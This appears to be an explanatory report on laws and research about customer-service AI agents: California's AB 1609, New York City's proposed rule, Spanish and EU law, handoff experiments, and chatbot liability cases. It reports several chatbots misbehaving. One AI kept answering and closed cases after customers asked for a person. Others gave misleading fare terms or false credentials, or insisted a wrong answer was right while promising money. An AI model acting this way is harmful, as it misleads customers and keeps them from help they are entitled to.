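During regular business hours, the company must give customers a simple way to ask for a human agent. A menu option, a common command such as "agent" or a spoken request is enough. The company must then make a good faith effort to connect the customer within 15 minutes, or to give her a specific appointment within one business day for an agent to contact her. The act does not let the customer choose between these options, so a company could offer everyone an appointment. Pharmacies can instead return a call within one business hour.

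After an agent answers, the company must try to keep each hold under 15 minutes and the total wait under an hour. The act does not specify whether the first wait, before anyone answers, counts toward the hour. If it doesn't, a customer could wait 75 minutes in total without the company exceeding a limit.

Regular business hours are those in which the company customarily provides customer service. The act mentions ten hours a day for five days or eight hours a day for seven, which is 50 or 56 of the 168 hours in a week. These schedules suggest that lawmakers did not intend to require night staff, although a prosecutor could argue that a company whose AI agent answers all night provides customer service all night.

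The 15-minute limit does not apply to requests by email, web form or voicemail, so Cursor's customers, who emailed Sam, could not have relied on it. They might still have been able to demand an appointment, because the exception removes only the duty to connect or respond within 15 minutes.

A company that has no phone service on January 1, 2027, does not have to start one if customers can promptly reach a human agent another way. This gives companies a reason to close a costly phone line before that date. Online businesses that have a phone line must post the number clearly on their websites.

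### The $80 fee, minute by minute

Suppose the woman with the disputed $80 fee lives in California, the company is large enough to be covered, and she opens the chat at 2:00 on a Tuesday afternoon.

| Time | What happens | What AB 1609 requires |
|---|---|---|
| 2:00 | An AI agent greets her and explains the charge | A clear notice in the chat, because she could take it for a person |
| 2:06 | She types "agent" | The chat must accept this as a request, and the 15 minutes begin |
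| 2:08 | The AI agent asks her to describe the problem again | The company may ask, but the time keeps running |
| 2:20 | A human agent joins | He is a minute early; the company could have given her an appointment by Wednesday afternoon instead |
| 2:24 | He puts her on hold to look into the charge | He should return by 2:39 |
| 2:37 | He tells her that the system blocks refunds after thirty days, and moves her to a supervisor's queue | The supervisor should answer by 2:52 |
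| 2:50 | The supervisor repeats the thirty-day rule and closes the chat | Nothing more |

She has waited 40 minutes and spoken to two people. The company has met every deadline and kept her $80.

Neither person needed the power to refund her, because the act's definition of a customer service agent does not mention authority. A contractor who can only read out the policy or paste in AI-drafted replies meets the definition. The act limits the time customers spend in "escalation queues" but does not require the company to have anyone to escalate to.

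The California Chamber of Commerce, the state's main business lobby, noticed this gap while the bill was still in the Senate. In its June 15 letter, *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer Service Chatbots* (2026), it asked whether any live agent would do or only one who could resolve the problem, and whether callbacks and appointments would count. The enacted text settles the second question by allowing appointments. It doesn't settle whether the agent must be able to resolve the problem, but a court that follows the definition would probably accept any live agent.

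Lawmakers had some reason not to require agents who can resolve every problem. Some customers are wrong about their bills, and an agent who correctly explains that a fee is due has helped them. If every agent had to be able to grant refunds, companies would have to trust new employees with money or staff the whole queue with supervisors. A narrower duty would avoid this by requiring the company to connect the customer to someone who can either decide her case or pass it to a person who will. In this example, the supervisor would then need the power to make an exception to the thirty-day rule, and the customer could at least get an answer to her argument that she never agreed to the terms.

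### Good faith and penalties

A 16-minute wait does not break the law if the company has met the act's good faith requirement by using "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed to achieve compliance. The act also excuses failures caused by emergencies, power or network outages, and unforeseen circumstances beyond the company's control. The good faith standard applies only to waiting times, so a company cannot use it to excuse hiding the option to ask for a person or presenting its chatbot as human.

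Staffing records could show whether a company made a real effort. Suppose 12 agents each finish a conversation every ten minutes, so they finish 72 an hour. If 90 customers an hour ask for a person, the queue grows by 18 an hour. When 18 people are waiting, a new customer waits about 15 minutes, so the company starts missing the limit after an hour. By the end of an eight-hour day the wait is about two hours, unless customers give up. One such day after a product recall would be excusable. If the company has the same shortage every Monday, it knows it will miss the limit and would struggle to call its staffing reasonable unless it offered appointments.

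Only public prosecutors can enforce the act. The penalty is up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one, but the act does not define how to count violations. If a company stranded 100 customers, the maximum would be $5,000 if a court counted the whole episode as one violation, or $995,000 if it counted one violation per customer. The larger amount is about 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company covered.

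AB 1609 gives customers no right to sue, but it leaves other laws in place. A customer might sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets people who have lost money challenge practices that violate other statutes. She would have to show that being unable to reach a person cost her money, which would be hard if the company never owed her a refund.

### The dispute over time limits

Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur wrote the bill. Its sponsor was a California district of the Communications Workers of America, a union whose members include call-center staff. When Zbur introduced the bill in January, his office presented it as a balance that let businesses keep using automation while guaranteeing that customers could reach a person within a reasonable time (Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur, 2026). The customers' complaint is real, but the union also has an interest in the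 outcome, since a duty to provide human agents protects its members' jobs.

Supporters' best argument for a fixed limit is that some customers can't wait. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called endless loops of automated replies "chatbot purgatory" and thought them especially harmful when the problem is sensitive or urgent. The Assembly Committee on Judiciary quoted Zbur on people seeking help with housing, utilities, health care and travel. A right to reach a person eventually does little for someone whose flight leaves in two hours. Prosecutors can also measure whether a company met a fixed limit, whereas a company can always argue about what is reasonable.

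The first detailed version, in March, allowed five minutes. The libertarian Reason Foundation opposed it in testimony that month. In *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026), the group accepted that reaching a human can be difficult but called the five-minute limit and a ten-minute cap on total holds too rigid. It also thought gaps in enforcement undermined the bill's goals.

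In the staffing example, 12 agents finish 72 conversations an hour, so a five-minute limit lets the company keep six people waiting and a 15-minute limit lets it keep 18. With the longer limit, the company can handle a short rush without extra staff, but neither limit helps if it has too few agents all day.

CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) has the official summary of each version, which makes it possible to see what the opponents won.

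| Term | March 2026 version | Enacted version |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach a person | 5 minutes | 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day |
| Total time on hold | 10 minutes | 1 hour |
| Standard | Connect the customer | Make a good faith effort to |
| Who must disclose a chatbot | Any operator of a customer service chatbot available in California | Companies with more than $500 million in revenue |
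| Complaints about being unable to reach a person | Company must have a process for them | No such duty |
| When a company is liable | For a "pattern or practice" of violations | For any violation |
| Maximum penalty | $10,000 | $5,000, then $10,000 |

Most of these changes favored business. The exception is that prosecutors no longer have to prove a pattern. Lawmakers also dropped some terms that would have helped customers at little cost, such as the April version's requirement that companies tell customers how long they would likely wait.

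CalChamber kept opposing the bill, although its language softened a little. Its April letter called the requirements "vastly infeasible and onerous". By then it was already arguing that the cost would fall on businesses of a certain size. In its May letter, after the move to 15 minutes, it conceded that some of the problems might be drafting issues but insisted the result was the same. In June it still warned of compliance costs, poorer service and higher prices.

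The warning about poorer service is plausible, but rejecting the bill, as CalChamber prefers, isn't the only remedy. A company that must answer within 15 minutes can comply most cheaply by hiring agents who pick up fast but can do very little. Letting customers book an appointment instead reduces that pressure, because it gives the company time to find someone who knows about the customer's problem. Many customers would probably rather wait a day for a competent agent than quickly reach one who can't do much, but the choice should be theirs.

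Software companies had a narrower objection. Business Software Alliance's *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer service chatbots* (2026), a letter dated August 25, supported the aim of protecting consumers but opposed covering services that businesses sell to each other. The exemption for lines intended solely for businesses or employees meets most of this objection, but it does not help a software company that uses one helpline for both households and corporate clients.

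### New York City's proposed rule

On October 20, 2026, New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed a rule on automated customer service. The city called it the first of its kind in the country, according to Sundaram (2026), in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*, although California had enacted AB 1609 three weeks earlier. The proposed rule reaches much further than California's act. It would apply to any company doing business in the city, whatever its size, and to any system in which technology does "substantially all" of the communicating, including old phone menus.

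New York City's proposed rules would require a business to tell customers at the start that they are not dealing with a human representative. The law firm Ashurst Perkins Coie's summary, *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service*, explains that omitting this notice would be a deceptive trade practice. So would promising customer service and then repeatedly and unreasonably sending people to irrelevant menus or giving them wrong answers. AB 1609 has no equivalent of this second rule, which covers the quality of the automated service.

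The city does not flatly require a human agent. If a business offers no way to reach one, the city would presume that it is breaking the rule, and the business would have to prove otherwise. It can avoid the presumption by offering a single step, such as "Press 0", that puts the customer in line for a person and gives an estimated wait. Brinsa (2026), in *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*, lists seven alternatives for times when nobody is available or the line is unreasonably long:

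- the hours when human agents work;
- a phone number;
- a live chat;
- a contact form;
- a number for text messages;
- an email address;
- a way to leave a message and request a callback, with a time by which to expect an answer.

These alternatives make the rule workable for a shop with one employee, who cannot answer within 15 minutes while serving someone at the counter. But they also weaken the rule, because a large bank could understaff its queue and send customers to a contact form. The city would then have to argue about whether the bank itself had made the wait unreasonably long. One person who commented on the proposal, after shouting at a pharmacy's AI phone system for more than four minutes, wanted only a voicemail inbox, not a human.

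Businesses would have to count, at least once a year, how many automated conversations they resolved without a transfer, and how many involved a customer who had used the system in the previous 72 hours. The second number can reveal whether a company is inflating the first by counting every closed chat as resolved. The check is imperfect, because it misses customers who give up for good and includes those who return with a new question.

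The case of the woman with the $80 fee would be relevant to both counts, but neither would show whether she got her money. The required logs separate customers who reached a person from those who only joined a queue or received an alternative, as Brinsa's website, Chatbots Behaving Badly, points out. They do not record whether that person corrected the charge. Automation has done worst in cases like hers. The city cites a 2023 Gartner survey in which customers who used a chatbot resolved 58% of returns and cancellations but only 17% of billing disputes. Today's AI agents would probably do better, except where they cannot grant a refund.

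Fines would be $525 for a first violation, $1,050 for a second and $3,500 for each later one. Violators would also have to compensate the people they harmed, which could matter more to her than a fine paid to the government. She would still have to show that the violation, rather than a valid thirty-day rule, cost her the $80.

Consumer groups welcomed the proposal. Protect Borrowers' *NYC Proposes Rule Banning AI Chatbot Abuses* (2026) notes that the department relied on research by Protect Borrowers and a center at Columbia Law School. Samuel Levine, the department's commissioner, said companies "hid behind technology to ignore customer complaints" and hopes other cities will copy the rule. The department scheduled a hearing for November 19, with written comments due in December. In early December the rule was still a proposal with no effective date. Levine said the timing would depend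 on how many comments the department received, and that companies would then get a transition period.

### Spain and the European Union

Spain's customer service law, Law 10/2025 of December 2025, is stricter than California's on speed, requiring companies to answer 95% of calls within three minutes on average. It applies to large companies and to providers of basic services such as energy, water and telecommunications. They may not rely only on automated replies for customer service, and must let customers reach a person if they ask for one. Companies have until late December 2026 to adapt.

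The Spanish law also generally requires a company to resolve a complaint within 15 working days. The woman with the $80 fee would therefore be entitled to a decision on her complaint, not just the conversation that AB 1609 gives her, though the company could still decide against her.

EU Directive 2023/2673 gives consumers a right to human intervention when they buy financial services online. Since June 19, 2026, a lender or insurer that uses tools such as chatbots has had to let customers reach a person on request before they sign, in the same language as the pre-contract information. After signing, customers have this right only "in justified cases", which the directive doesn't define. A fee dispute that an AI agent cannot resolve seems likely to qualify, but a bank could reply that the right is part of the directive's rules on explaining contracts, so its employee only has to explain the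 fee and needn't reconsider it. A customer's right to have a person review an automated decision comes from other laws.

EU law is vaguer about other purchases. In Case C-649/17, decided in 2019, a German consumer association argued that Amazon should show its phone number clearly before customers ordered. The Court of Justice ruled that an online shop did not always have to provide a phone number, as long as customers could contact it quickly and communicate with it efficiently. An online chat or a callback could be enough. Since May 2022, an amendment to the Consumer Rights Directive has required shops to give both a phone number and an email address.

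The Court did not consider AI agents. A shop could publish a phone number that only an AI answers and argue that this is quick and efficient. That might be true for a question about delivery. But if the AI has misunderstood a customer three times, the communication is hardly efficient, even if it is quick, so the ruling may indirectly help her reach a person.

### Federal proposals in the United States

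No general federal law gives American customers a right to reach a human. The Keep Call Centers in America Act, which Senators Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, and Jim Justice, a Republican, introduced in July 2025, would come closest. It would require companies to disclose at the start of an interaction where an agent is located and whether they are using AI, and to transfer customers to a human agent in the United States on request. It would also cut off federal grants and loans to companies that move call centers abroad. The Communications Workers of America supports the bill, but Congress has not passed it.

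The Federal Communications Commission opened a rulemaking on call centers in 2026. It covers only communications companies and is mainly about bringing work back from overseas, partly by letting customers ask for an agent in the United States.

Both proposals try to serve customers who want to reach a person and workers who want to keep jobs in the United States. These aims can conflict. An agent in Manila who can refund $80 helps the customer more than one in Ohio who can't, and a company that must pay American wages for every transfer has a stronger incentive to discourage customers from asking for a person.

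## How to hand a conversation from AI to a human and back

A handoff can go badly even if the company connects the customer to a person within fifteen minutes. She may have to explain her problem twice, or she may not notice that a person has replaced the AI. When a handoff is triggered, the company announces it to the customer. She then waits while the company passes the record of her conversation to a human agent, who introduces himself and may later return her to the AI.

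### When to hand over

| Trigger | Reasonable rule | What a bad rule leads to |
|---|---|---|
| The customer asks for a person | Transfer her on the first request | The AI keeps answering and closes the case, as Cursor's did |
| The AI keeps failing | Transfer her after two failed attempts at the same problem | She gets the same help article a third time |
| The customer is getting angry | Transfer her at the first signs, for example when she repeats herself | The human agent takes over a quarrel |
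| The stakes are high | Transfer her before the AI proposes a solution | She acts on a wrong answer about a debt or a closed account |

Two attempts is a rule of thumb, not an experimental finding. The best evidence on handoff triggers comes from Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment there in August 2024 with 647 customer service workers. Alibaba randomly chose 302 of them to supervise an AI agent that handled standard requests, while the others answered every chat themselves. Software alerted the supervisor when a request was beyond the AI or the customer seemed frustrated. Supervisors could also take over without an alert.

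The researchers then compared 11,069 of the AI's chats with similar chats that human agents had handled from start to finish:

| What happened in the AI's chat | Share of chats | Length | Customers who came back within a week | Rating, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software found the request was beyond the AI | 44% | 21% longer | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Software detected frustration or doubt | 9% | 50% longer | 6 points more | 0.93 lower |
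| Supervisor took over unprompted | 12% | 10% longer | 3 points fewer (uncertain) | 0.52 lower |
| AI finished alone | 35% | 48% shorter | No clear difference | 0.86 lower |

The lengths differ from those in the paper, which reads coefficients on a logarithmic scale directly as percentages.

Handing a chat to a human after a technical failure seems to repair most of the damage. Customers rated these chats about as highly as all-human ones, and the data rule out a drop of more than about 0.2 points. Chats the AI finished alone got lower ratings, although those customers came back no more often. Only about one customer in six left a rating, and ratings measure trust only indirectly.

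Handoffs after a customer became frustrated went much worse. Wang and colleagues think human agents saw these chats as lost causes and tried less hard. Compared with handoffs after a technical failure, the agents sent 11% fewer messages and took the initiative in 44% of chats instead of 57%, though they expressed as much empathy. Angry customers may also have left before the agents could do more.

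The comparison probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers matched chats partly on the mood of the customer's first message, before anything had gone wrong, so they compared customers who later became frustrated to customers who probably mostly did not.

The evidence for early transfer has a similar weakness. Supervisors who took over unprompted usually did so earlier than those prompted by a frustration alert, and fewer of their customers came back. But they chose which chats to enter, and may have chosen the ones they could fix. The difference in ratings between these chats and the ones with frustration alerts could also be due to chance. A company could test the effect of timing by making the alert go off earlier for a randomly chosen group of customers.

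Earlier alerts would also cause unnecessary transfers. Suppose 90 of 1,000 customers would become angry, and an early alert flags 60 of them along with a tenth of the other 910. The company would transfer 151 customers to help 60. That may be worthwhile for disputed bills, but not for questions about opening hours.

Surveys suggest less recovery, but they measure intentions. Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 customers in February and March, and only 27% said they would try a chatbot again after a bad experience. While 49% said they would have used a chatbot if the company had provided one, only 7% had used one in their latest contact. Gartner attributes this gap to past bad experiences, but some of these customers may not have had a chatbot available. A company can learn more by checking its own records to see whether customers who went through a handoff start with the AI the next time.

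### Announcing that a person can help

A company can tell customers about its human agents at the start or wait until the AI fails. An experiment by Yu-Shan Huang and Paula Dootson supports telling them at the start. Dootson's Australian university, QUT, reports in *Chatbots cost-effective but can create customer fury* that customers were more likely to become aggressive if they learned only after a failure that a person was available. But customers who felt they were participating heavily in the service reacted worse to the early offer, perhaps because it suggested that the company had staff but didn't think them worth a person's time. Participants responded to a scenario, so the experiment doesn't show how often real customers lose their tempers.

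The announcement should also be accurate. "One moment, please" hides the change of speaker, and "A specialist will review your case" suggests that the human agent can decide the case, which they may have no power to do.

### What happens when customers know about the staff

The most detailed evidence on announcements comes from a telecommunications company whose chat agent introduced itself as "Lisa, an automated chatbot". A team of human agents worked behind Lisa, but the company had never mentioned them to customers. For two weeks in February 2019, Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues randomly varied what 8,966 customers learned about these human agents (*More Than a Bot?*, 2023).

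Lisa's software estimated what each message was about. If its confidence score was above 95%, it sent a stored reply. Otherwise the message went to a human agent, who could approve Lisa's suggested reply, edit it or write a new one. Human agents stepped in during 61% of chats.

One group of customers was not told about the human staff. When an agent stepped in, the chatbot Lisa said only that she was "looking for an answer". A second group read in the welcome message that if Lisa didn't know the answer, "my human colleague will read your message and give you an answer". A third group was told about the human colleague only when one stepped in, and a fourth was told both times.

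| Disclosure | Words per customer message | Staff replies per 1,000 chats | Staff minutes per 1,000 chats | Belief that a human was involved, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1 | 740 | 640 | 1.5 |
| At the start | 8.8 | 1,030 | 880 | 3.8 |
| When a person stepped in | 7.2 | 1,020 | 900 | 6.2 |
| Both | 8.9 | 1,260 | 1,050 | 6.1 |

The last column comes from 120 other people, who watched videos of the four versions.

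Customers who learned about the staff at the start wrote 23% longer messages. They also used more pronouns, prepositions and other words that people leave out when they type only keywords. Instead of writing "wrong bill", a customer might greet Lisa, explain that a bill had arrived and ask for help. Lisa's software handled such messages less well, so it passed more of them to the staff. Gnewuch and colleagues estimate that disclosure raised the cost of human involvement by 38% to 70%.

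Those percentages are large because the starting point was low. Telling customers when a person stepped in added about 16 seconds of staff time per chat. For a service with a million chats a year, that is about 4,300 hours, or the work of two or three full-time employees.

Longer messages can't explain all the extra work. Customers who learned about the staff only when one stepped in wrote barely more words on average than those who never learned, yet received 38% more staff replies. The researchers found a small change in these customers' style using a statistical model, but other changes in behavior probably mattered too. For example, chats with either notice lasted about a minute longer, and customers who received the early notice asked for a person more often.

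Disclosure didn't make the staff more successful at solving problems. The early notice also made customers' messages slightly more negative, which seems inconsistent with the finding that mentioning staff early prevents aggression. The researchers suggest that people vent more to a person, or that they resent being left with a chatbot when staff are available.

### Concern about making a good impression

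Gnewuch and colleagues attribute the change in how customers write to their concern about how they appear to others. People adjust their speech to everyone who might be listening. Typing bare keywords seems normal with a machine but rude with a person, so customers who know that a human agent may read their messages write for that reader as well.

To test this, the researchers asked 288 people to contact a fictitious company about an unexpectedly high phone bill. Only a chatbot answered, but in some versions it said it was consulting a human colleague. All versions paused for 50 seconds, about as long as a real employee would take. Participants rated how concerned they had been about making a good impression. The average was 2.7 out of 7 when the chatbot didn't mention a human colleague and between 3.5 and 3.7 when it did. Those who were more concerned also wrote in a more human-oriented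 style.

This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the researchers varied the disclosure, not the concern itself. Concern accounted for only about 36% of the early notice's effect on writing style and 28% of the later notice's, so other causes may also have contributed. Participants' views of the chatbot's competence and warmth did not explain the results. In a further experiment with 410 people, neutral wording had the same effect, which ruled out the possibility that customers wrote more because "If I don't know the answer" made Lisa sound incompetent.

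The researchers suggest that a company could limit the length of messages or tell customers that its staff don't mind messages written as if to a robot. They didn't test either idea, and both could backfire in a dispute, because someone like the woman with the $80 fee needs more than keywords to explain that she never agreed to the terms.

Current AI agents understand full sentences much better than Lisa did, so politeness should now cause fewer handoffs. Customers may still write more, or ask for a person more often, once they know one is there.

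### The wait

People dislike transfers even when they save time. In *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service* (2025), Kagan, Dada and Hathaway had participants choose repeatedly between two routes to the same reward. One route had a single wait and a single server, while the other started immediately but could require a second wait and a second server. Participants had to sit through some of the waits they chose, so the experiment measured behavior and not just opinions.

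Someone who cared only about total time would have taken the two-stage route in about 5.5 of every 11 choices. Participants took it 4.5 times when the waits were short and 4.3 times when they were long. They underused it even in a version that didn't mention chatbots and told them exactly how long each route would take. They became more reluctant when they didn't know whether the first stage would succeed. Labeling the first server a chatbot made them more reluctant still, but only when the waits were long.

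Stating the average total time for each route made participants more willing to start with the chatbot, by up to 20 percentage points when waits were long. When waits were short, participants preferred a chatbot that said it couldn't help to one that always proposed an answer.

Customers the AI couldn't help should also not have to go to the back of the queue. Kagan and colleagues modeled a service in which these customers wait 10% less than people who went straight to a human agent. They estimated that more customers would then try the chatbot first, which would cut staffing costs by roughly 12% to 15% in a moderately busy service. However, the stages in the experiment lasted only about 20 or 40 seconds on average, and people could choose quite differently when facing a fifteen-minute wait.

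While a customer waits for a human, the AI agent should tell her roughly how long the wait will be and let her leave without losing her place in the queue. If she gets no updates, she may close the chat, and a careless company may then count her case as resolved by the AI.

### Passing on the record

*Customer Service Operations* (2026) describes a survey in which customers preferred "warm" transfers, where the first agent passes on the relevant information, and strongly disliked "cold" transfers, where the agent doesn't. The survey recorded stated preferences, so it doesn't show how many customers give up when they have to repeat themselves.

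The Taobao experiment can't isolate the effect of making customers repeat themselves either. Chats that a human agent took over after a technical failure lasted 21% longer than all-human ones, or about a minute and a half on a chat of average length, but the extra time includes the AI's failed attempt as well as any repetition. A company could measure the effect by randomly withholding the summary from some human agents for a short time, then comparing how long customers take and how many leave.

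If a customer takes two minutes to repeat a problem and an agent can read a good summary of it in 20 seconds, the summary saves each of them 100 seconds per handoff. At 1,000 handoffs a day, a service would save almost 28 hours of staff time, and its customers would save as much in total.

Common customer service software can already give the human agent a record of the conversation. According to *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026), Microsoft's Copilot Studio sends the conversation history and relevant data, Intercom's Fin can add an AI-written summary, and Salesforce's Agentforce keeps email conversations in one thread. None of these features checks whether the human agent has understood the case.

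*Can Small Language Models Handle Context-Summarized Multi-Turn Customer-Service QA?* (2026) used a checklist for conversation summaries that would also suit a handoff. It covers the customer's request and its status, completed identity checks, exact names, dates and amounts, and any promises or deadlines. For a dispute, the company should add what the AI has already told the customer and her argument in her own words, because a summary like "Customer unhappy about fee" would omit her point about the terms.

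If the case moves to a supervisor or back to the AI, the software should write each new summary from the full conversation. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) tested handoffs between AI agents and found that most of the loss came from summarizing earlier summaries. Working from the original record removed that loss. The experiments did not involve customer service, but a human agent who reads only a summary of a summary faces the same risk.

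### The introduction and the return to the AI

The human agent should give his name, say that he is a person and restate the problem in a sentence. If he has misunderstood the summary, the customer can correct him immediately. He should also say what he can do, so that she doesn't spend ten minutes arguing for a refund he can't grant.

The human agent needs a different name and picture from the AI's. If both appear as "Emma", the customer can't tell which of them promised her a refund, and if the human says she is a person, the customer may think a person wrote the AI's next message too. In the phone-bill experiment, participants who read that a human colleague was stepping in mostly agreed that a human was involved, but still thought they were chatting with a bot. They were in fact chatting with a bot, but a real human agent who answers under the chatbot's name could easily leave the same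 impression.

Companies often neglect the handover back to the AI. Lisa's software processed every new message first, even after a human agent had stepped in. A customer could therefore read that a colleague was answering, get that colleague's reply and then get an automatic reply to the next question. The experiment's notices told customers when a human agent joined the conversation but not when the agent left.

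When the AI agent takes over again, it should say so, repeat any promise the human agent made and explain how to reach a person again. The human agent should not hand back an unresolved dispute, because the customer would have to argue with software that has already failed to help her.

### Three ways to mark the speaker

| Policy | What the customer learns | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Mark every change of speaker | Who is answering now | One missed notice misleads her, because she relies on the others |
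| Announce once that both may answer | That a person might answer at some point | She has to guess who wrote each message |
| Mark only the AI | Which messages the AI wrote, if she notices the labels | She may not realize that a person has taken over |

The telecommunications experiment comes closest to comparing these policies. One group of customers received a notice each time a person stepped in, which marked most changes of speaker. Another group was told about the staff once, in the welcome message. The group that received no disclosure saw the human agents' replies under Lisa's label too. This was worse than marking only the AI, because the label was false for part of the chat.

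The evidence favors marking every change. People who watched chats with a notice each time a human stepped in were nearly certain that a human was involved, while those who saw only the early announcement were unsure. The two policies took almost the same staff time. Marking only the AI may be cheaper, but the savings in the experiment came from hiding the staff. Many participants in the phone-bill experiment said they wanted to know about human involvement, and some said they would feel fooled if they found out later. The researchers recorded only what participants said and did not measure whether any real customers left.

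Adding the early announcement to the later notices increased staff time from 900 to 1,050 minutes per 1,000 chats without making the human's involvement clearer. The early announcement is still worth having where customers may reveal something private before they know that staff can read it.

These results concern a text service in 2019. They don't show how customers react to a notice that the AI has returned, whether spoken notices work as well on the phone, or which policy keeps customers longest.

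### What to tell the woman with the $80 fee

Suppose the company marks every change of speaker, the human agent is called Daniel, and his supervisor can make exceptions to the thirty-day rule. The company could use these messages:

| Moment | Label | Message |
|---|---|---|
| The chat opens | AI | "You're chatting with an AI, not a person. I can explain charges. You can ask for a person at any time, and they will see this chat." |
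| She asks for a person | AI | "I'm transferring you to a person on our billing team. The wait is about four minutes. I'll tell them that you dispute an $80 fee because you never agreed to the terms. Is that right?" |
| Daniel takes over | Daniel, a person | "Hi, I'm Daniel, and I'm a person. I've read your chat. You say you never agreed to the terms behind the $80 fee. I can request a refund, but I can't override the billing system if it refuses." |
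| Daniel sends a draft that he has checked and edited | Daniel, a person, with AI help | "I understand why you're disputing this fee. I've requested the refund and will tell you the result here." |
| The system rejects the refund | Daniel, a person | "The system refused automatically because the fee is 34 days old and the limit is 30. Nobody has considered your point about the terms yet. I've sent it to my supervisor, who will email you by Thursday." |
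| Daniel returns her to the AI | AI | "Daniel has left, and you're chatting with an AI again. His supervisor will email you about the fee by Thursday. I can check your contact details. Type 'agent' to reach a person." |

EU law probably doesn't require the words "with AI help" if Daniel has properly reviewed the draft. Including them is more candid, but people value sympathy less when they suspect that AI helped to write it. Daniel could avoid the problem by writing the sympathetic sentence himself and using the software for dates and amounts.

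If Daniel sends an AI draft without checking it, the label should be "Written by AI, sent by Daniel". He also has to delete the words "after review" from the refusal the AI drafted, because they are false and an accurate label would not correct them.

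## Who answers for a decision the AI made or shaped

A company is usually responsible for what its AI agent tells customers, whether or not it has told them the agent is an AI. If software turns a customer down, the customer may have a right to an explanation or to a review by a person, but generally only if the decision is serious and no person had a real part in it.

### What Air Canada's chatbot promised

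Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already traveled could claim the reduced rate "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". But the reply linked to a page that did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the reduction within a week. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still refused to pay.

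Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal saw the chatbot as part of the airline's website, and the airline as responsible for everything on the site.

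The legal claim was negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement carelessly, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this caused a loss. The tribunal accepted all five points. It saw no reason why a customer should check one part of a company's website against another.

The tribunal awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to $812.02. Accounts of the case often cite $880, which is the amount Moffatt claimed. The award should probably have been $10 higher, because the two fares listed in the decision add up to $1,640.36, not the $1,630.36 the tribunal used.

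The decision doesn't bind other courts, and Air Canada defended itself poorly. It gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and it relied on contract terms without producing them. A company that could show that it had tested its chatbot carefully might argue that it had not been negligent.

### Later cases

Courts had held companies to the output of simpler machines long before *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. Sookman (2024) calls that ruling an incremental development of the law on pre-programmed tools. In one older American case, the insurer State Farm had to honor a policy renewal its computer had made.

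A German court went further in May 2026. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association, had sued Aesthetify, a beauty-treatment company run by two doctors known as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. When asked, the company's chatbot said that the two were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, and it also gave them two specialist titles that don't exist. The company argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that another firm had built it, and that its training material contained no such claims.

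The Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected these arguments. Aesthetify had chosen to use the chatbot and set the limits within which it answered. After the complaint, the company had easily stopped the false answers with a new instruction and a keyword filter, so the court found that it had enough control over the chatbot. The court therefore treated the chatbot as a technical tool and its answers as the company's own conduct. It ordered the company to stop making the claims or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each further violation.

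The judges did not decide whether a company is also liable for false answers that a user provokes with leading questions. They allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, and in June CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) listed the judgment as not final.

DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that courts may be moving toward holding companies "strictly liable" for their chatbots, or liable even without fault. The term fits the Hamm ruling better than *Moffatt*. The German court was deciding whether to stop a misleading commercial practice, which doesn't require proof of negligence, while the Canadian tribunal found that the airline had been careless. As of June 2026, DLA Piper knew of no similar American decision. California's AB 316, passed in 2025, nevertheless bars a company that developed, modified or used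 an AI system from defending a civil suit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The company can still dispute what caused the harm and whether it was foreseeable.

Promises raise a further problem because the customer wants the company to honor a deal, not repay a loss. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* discusses an anonymous Reddit post about a British shop whose chatbot offered 80% off to a customer, who then ordered more than £8,000 of goods. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a company can be bound by a deal if it led the customer to reasonably believe that its representative had the authority to make it. A customer could reasonably believe that a 10% discount offered by a shop's own chatbot was authorized, but 80% off a large order looks more like a mistake. A customer who had talked the bot into the discount would have an even weaker case.

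A Chinese court refused to enforce a promise made by a general AI service's chatbot. *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay* (Li, 2026) describes a user who asked the chatbot about a university and got the wrong location for its main campus. Its later replies said the answer was right and offered 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. The Hangzhou Internet Court held that the promise did not express any legal intent of the developer. The ruling gives little help to a shop whose bot misstates its refund terms, because that customer has asked the seller about its own business.

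### Why disclosure did not settle liability

Moffatt and Air Canada both accepted that Moffatt had not been chatting with an employee. Even a perfect notice that the answers came from an AI would have given Moffatt no new information and left the airline's liability unchanged. Customers need to know a company's terms and can reasonably expect its official channels to state them accurately.

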